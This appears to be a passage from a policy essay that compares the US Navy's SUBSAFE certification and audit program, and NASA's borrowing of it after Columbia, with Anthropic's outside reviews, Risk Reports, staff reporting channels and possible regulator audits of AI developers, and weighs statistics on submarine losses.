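Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not assess whether the results were safe. It is the closest match to a SUBSAFE audit, because reviewers can compare what the company did with a written rule. But SUBSAFE's written rules include technical requirements for the submarine, so compliance with them is also evidence about the submarine's physical condition.

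The company also invites outsiders to judge the reasoning in its Risk Reports. The policy requires this only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to assess the risk. Since April the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. These rules are stricter than the Navy's practice of sending auditors from neighboring yards. But the Navy finishes its audits before it certifies a submarine, while an outside review of a Risk Report may not be finished until after Anthropic's executives have made their decision.

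METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published three such reviews this year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research. The Navy does not certify a submarine under SUBSAFE if the evidence is inadequate, whereas Anthropic's policy does not require the company to halt a model because of a reviewer's finding.

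The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Such a disagreement is useful to the public, and METR had good access to the evidence.

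Reporting is slower than in the Navy. Anthropic generally discloses noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described in its next Risk Report, which can be months away. The August report disclosed one such lapse. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that for 11 months the company had run 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models without the filters meant to catch dangerous biological requests. A 24-hour reporting rule only helps once someone notices a problem, but a regular audit comparing the filters in use with those on paper might have found this one sooner.

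The shipyard cases suggest that a company's own employees may be its best auditors. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It also shows them the evidence, though less widely than before. In April, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the unredacted Risk Reports. Since July, the company has promised to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the other staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cites the need to protect very sensitive information as the company grows. That is a reasonable concern, but each restriction leaves fewer people who could notice altered evidence.

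### One customer and many competitors

Leveson thinks most of SUBSAFE's important components could work in commercial industry. Many of the roughly 40,000 people in the program already work for private contractors. She thinks commercial companies differ mainly in their basic goals. Her argument is convincing about the work itself, since private companies can keep the records, train the welders and host the auditors. But they do it because the Navy won't accept a submarine otherwise.

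The Navy is the only customer for American nuclear submarines. It writes the requirements into every contract, pays for the extra work and decides when a boat is ready. A shipyard can therefore take an extra month to fix a weld without losing the Navy's business to a rival with lower standards. An AI company with a similar delay may lose customers to a competitor, and none of those customers can demand its training records.

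The Navy's leverage as the only customer also has limits. Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that Newport News is one of only two firms that build submarines for the Navy. After three rounds of weld problems there, the Navy could investigate, inspect again and seek repayment, but it could hardly switch to another builder. The government likewise agreed to drop its charge against Bradken, the Navy's leading supplier of these castings, if the company complied with a reform agreement for three years.

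A regulator could take over part of the Navy's role. Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare those results with limits set in advance before certifying an AI model for deployment. Anthropic writes that third parties judging whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. Such a system would also address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, provided the rules covered its main competitors, including those abroad.

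Peer audits would be harder to copy. A SUBSAFE-style team for an AI company would consist mostly of engineers from its competitors, who would see trade secrets and might be able to delay a rival's product. If competitors organized the audits themselves, they might also raise concerns under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Checking a rival's records against a published standard is very different from agreeing to delay a product, but companies might still want legal clarity first.

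The Navy's arrangement may offer a way around the antitrust problem. NAVSEA sets the requirements, leads the audit and decides what to do about the findings, so the shipyards do not set standards for one another. A regulator that borrowed engineers from several AI companies on the same terms would probably face less antitrust risk than companies that organized the audits themselves.

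## What the safety record proves, and what happened when others copied the program

People who recommend borrowing the Navy's arrangement usually cite its loss record as evidence that it works. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only Scorpion, which was not certified. Other accounts put the earlier figure at 15. Leaving Thresher out of the 16 would explain the difference, but WHRO (2023), a public broadcaster in Virginia, counts 16 losses before Thresher. The discrepancy is hard to settle because neither Sullivan nor NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), which also gives 16, lists the boats, but it makes little difference to the argument.

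The record still stood in April 2025, when Rear Admiral Todd Weeks repeated it at a memorial service (NAVSEA, 2025), and no loss has been reported since.

### How surprising are 63 years without a loss?

If losses happen at random and at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ, where λ is the expected number of losses. For the 63 years from 1964 to 2026, that chance depends heavily on which earlier losses are used to estimate the rate.

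| Earlier losses used to set the rate | Expected losses, 1964–2026 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, 1915–1963 (15 in 49 years) | 19.3 | 1 in 240 million |
| All accidents, 1946–1963 (3 in 18 years) | 10.5 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Flooding through the boat's own systems, 1946–1963 (1 in 18 years) | 3.5 | 1 in 33 |

The 1915 baseline includes primitive boats from the First World War. By the usual accounts, battery explosions destroyed Cochino in 1949 and a collision sank Stickleback in 1958. That makes Thresher the only one of the three postwar losses of the kind SUBSAFE was designed to prevent.

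A 1 in 33 chance, or 3 percent, is weaker evidence that SUBSAFE worked than it sounds, because the Navy created the program in response to the loss of Thresher. The "before" period therefore had to end with a disaster, which makes the earlier loss rate look worse than it was. Excluding Thresher, there were no losses of this kind between 1946 and 1963 and none afterward, so there is no improvement to explain.

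Even with Thresher in the count, one loss is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the danger never changed and exactly one such loss was going to happen in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, the chance of its falling in the first 18 years would be 18/81, or 22 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the 63 years since then without such a loss are compatible with a true rate as high as one every 21 years, which is hardly better than the one loss in the first 18 years.

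The evidence is clearer when accidents of every kind are counted. The Navy has lost four submarines since 1946, counting Scorpion, and three of the losses came in the first 18 years. If the rate had never changed, the chance of three or more of the four coming that early would be only about 4 percent, so submarines probably did become safer. But part of the improvement was in battery explosions and collisions, so not all of it is due to SUBSAFE.

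### Better boats, a changed fleet and other navies

One rival explanation is that the Navy got better at building and running submarines. The specification for each new class builds on lessons from earlier ones. Naval Reactors, the organization Rickover founded to run nuclear propulsion, also has a clean record. By August 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. SUBSAFE came after Naval Reactors, and the board traced some of SUBSAFE's practices to Naval Reactors' philosophy. The careful selection and training of nuclear crews might therefore explain part of both records.

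The fleet has also changed. A timeline in NASA (2002) shows American submarine construction falling from five boats a year to one every two years. Orders later recovered to two Virginia-class boats a year between 2011 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). Submarines in port are not exposed to the dangers of a deep dive. GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that attack submarines lost more than 15,000 operational days in ten years to maintenance delays and idle time, equivalent to keeping about four boats out of service for the whole decade.

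Four idle boats are too few to explain the record. Still, a proper comparison would use losses per submarine-year at sea rather than per calendar year. If time at sea had fallen by half, for example, the expected number of Thresher-type losses would drop from 3.5 to about 1.75, and the chance of none would rise to 17 percent.

Comparisons with other navies don't settle the matter either. Soviet and Russian submarines have a much worse record, as Scharre pointed out, but a fire sank Komsomolets in 1989 and a torpedo explosion sank Kursk in 2000, and SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent either kind of accident. Britain's Royal Navy has not lost a submarine at sea since HMS Affray sank in 1951, 12 years before SUBSAFE began, though a clean record is less surprising for its much smaller fleet.

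### A collision and some audits

In January 2005, USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain. It was 525 feet down and moving at about 30 miles an hour, according to an article reposted by the Submarine Industrial Base Council, a suppliers' group. One sailor died, but the boat surfaced without flooding and returned to Guam under its own power. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher* (2022) also lists USS Hartford and USS Connecticut as SUBSAFE-certified boats that survived serious accidents.

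San Francisco's survival after hitting an undersea mountain is better evidence for SUBSAFE than another year without an accident, because the hull and the means of surfacing both had to work after a shock far outside normal use. But no uncertified boat went through the same collision, so nobody knows how much certification added to a strong hull design. SUBSAFE also does not cover navigation, so it could not have prevented the collision.

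Audits provide more evidence than the loss record because they find many more faults than there are sinkings. Sullivan says that by the time the Navy recognized its complacency in the mid-1980s, people had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements, and several SUBSAFE components had broken down. These problems did not show up in the loss record.

The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), the most recent outside check, judged the oversight of three Virginia-class submarines effective. In June 2023, the squadron in charge of USS New Hampshire had rated its SUBSAFE program below standards and listed six deficiencies, two of them serious enough to affect the submarine's certification. The crew worked out the causes and fixed the problems, and a checklist completed before the submarine next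 went to sea showed no urgent repairs outstanding. The inspector general's team examined only four maintenance work packages, from two boats, but the New Hampshire case shows people in the program finding faults and correcting them before anyone got hurt.

### What NASA copied

NASA began studying the Navy's submarine program in August 2002 and finished an interim report on 20 December. The report found large differences between NASA and the Navy. NASA's program managers controlled their own technical requirements and could negotiate them, which the Navy did not allow. NASA's safety staff advised and supported the same programs they were supposed to check. The Navy used the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger in its safety training, while NASA had not yet built a formal course around it.

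The report suggested that NASA might want an independent organization to check compliance. It said that a central technical authority like the Navy's would probably not be practical, and that its suggestions did not imply that NASA's existing safety processes were inadequate.

In January 2003, 40 NAVSEA staff spent a week at Kennedy Space Center learning how NASA prepared and certified the shuttle. Columbia launched while they were there, and a piece of insulating foam struck its wing on the way up. On 1 February, six weeks after the date on the report, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

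The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years and that managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for images of the damage, managers in effect required them to prove first that it was dangerous, which is what the images might have shown. The board thought the requirement should have been to prove that the shuttle was safe, as a shipyard has to prove that a weld is sound.

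The board cited SUBSAFE as one of three models for NASA and told the agency to create an independent technical authority. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only the authority could waive technical standards, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Eight months earlier, NASA's own report had described a very similar arrangement as impractical. The board also wanted headquarters to take direct control of the shuttle program's safety staff.

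Another of the board's models was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Unlike submarines, rockets fail often enough for someone to measure a difference in failure rates. The board gave a rate of 2.9 percent for launches that involved Aerospace and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The rockets and customers differ, so checking may not account for the whole gap.

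SpaceNews reported that Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, wanted a process that would still work a year or 18 months later, when cost and schedule pressures had returned. NASA first gave technical authority to individual experts paid from a headquarters fund. After about a year, a new administrator began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments and dropped the word "independent" from its name, although the authority stayed outside the program managers' chain of command. The later system has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes it as carrying out the board's recommendation. Technical authority was still part of the agency's governance policy in 2023 (NASA 2023).

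NASA kept the structure for two decades, but the pressures that worried Gehman persisted. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule suffered propulsion failures and temporarily lost full control while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the agency's "limited-touch" management of Boeing, which had left NASA without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that NASA's wish to keep two companies flying crews had also influenced how it viewed the risks.

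The 2002 report anticipated some of this. NASA was considering lighter oversight for its next spacecraft, and the report advised it to first study the Navy's close supervision of contractors more closely. To its credit, NASA eventually decided that Starliner was not safe enough to bring the astronauts home, and flew it back empty.

NASA is still adjusting the arrangement. In February 2026 its safety panel listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges, NASA reported. *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, lists assured independence from cost and schedule pressure among the panel's principles for fixing it. In May, Isaacman (2026) announced in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* that the associate administrator would also serve as NASA's chief engineer. He argued that this fits the Columbia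 board's conclusions because the mission directorates now report directly to him and the associate administrator can give technical advice without running the missions. He also asked for proposals to strengthen the technical authorities while preserving their independence.

An organization chart is easier to copy than the circumstances that make people respect it. Many of the Navy's senior managers and submarine designers ride along on sea trials, so they have a personal stake in the quality of the welds, whereas few people at NASA will ever fly on what they approve.

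### New hazards inside the Navy

The Navy itself has extended the method more easily, partly because the same offices stay in charge. These offices also certify deep-submergence systems, such as the research vehicle Alvin and the chambers that divers use to leave a submarine. The standard is again maximum reasonable assurance, but the hazards include explosions, fumes from materials and unsafe breathing air.

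Computerized steering, known as fly-by-wire, was a bigger step, because a software fault could send a boat too deep even if every pipe were sound. The Navy used it on the Seawolf class as well as the Virginia class, whose first boat entered service in 2004. The Navy wrote its own software rules and also looked for outside help. When its exchange with NASA resumed in October 2003, it sent 18 software experts to spend a week with their NASA counterparts.

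All these extensions, including the one to software, dealt with hazards that engineers could describe in advance.

### Learning after a loss

The Navy created SUBSAFE only after Thresher sank, even though a pipe joint had failed earlier on Barbel. After the loss, it still had other submarines, investigators, money and time to change its rules. NASA had much of the Navy's advice in writing before Columbia's last flight, and reorganized afterward. If nobody recovers from the first AI catastrophe, developers won't have the chance to make such changes, which is why Byrnes worries about systems that have to work the first time.

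Naval Reactors is a more encouraging example, because it built its safety record without first having a reactor accident. It studied accidents elsewhere, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Army's SL-1 reactor. Between 1996 and 2003 it taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger disaster. AI companies could study one another's failures in the same way, since most are survivable. How much this would protect them depends on how closely the small failures resemble the large ones.

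### Five years against a few months

The Navy has about five years to gather evidence while a submarine is being built. The final stage, from the crew's dockside rehearsal through sea trials to delivery, typically takes about three months. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so certification this slow might finish just as a model's successor came out.

Fixing what auditors find takes time too. NAVSEA's 2025 audit of the office that manages attack submarines found that the office was not keeping some serialized records properly. In April 2026, the Department of War Inspector General reported that the correction was still unfinished and that NAVSEA had extended the deadline to the end of May. That delay is tolerable for submarines, which serve for decades, but an AI company might retire a model before its records were corrected.

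Some of the work would carry over from one model to the next, such as a developer's procedures for testing models, controlling access and keeping records. Many AI evaluations are also much faster than inspecting a hull. But a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and the predecessor's test results provide little information about those. The Navy, by contrast, can reuse what it knows about an old class of submarine because water pressure acts on a new one in the same way.
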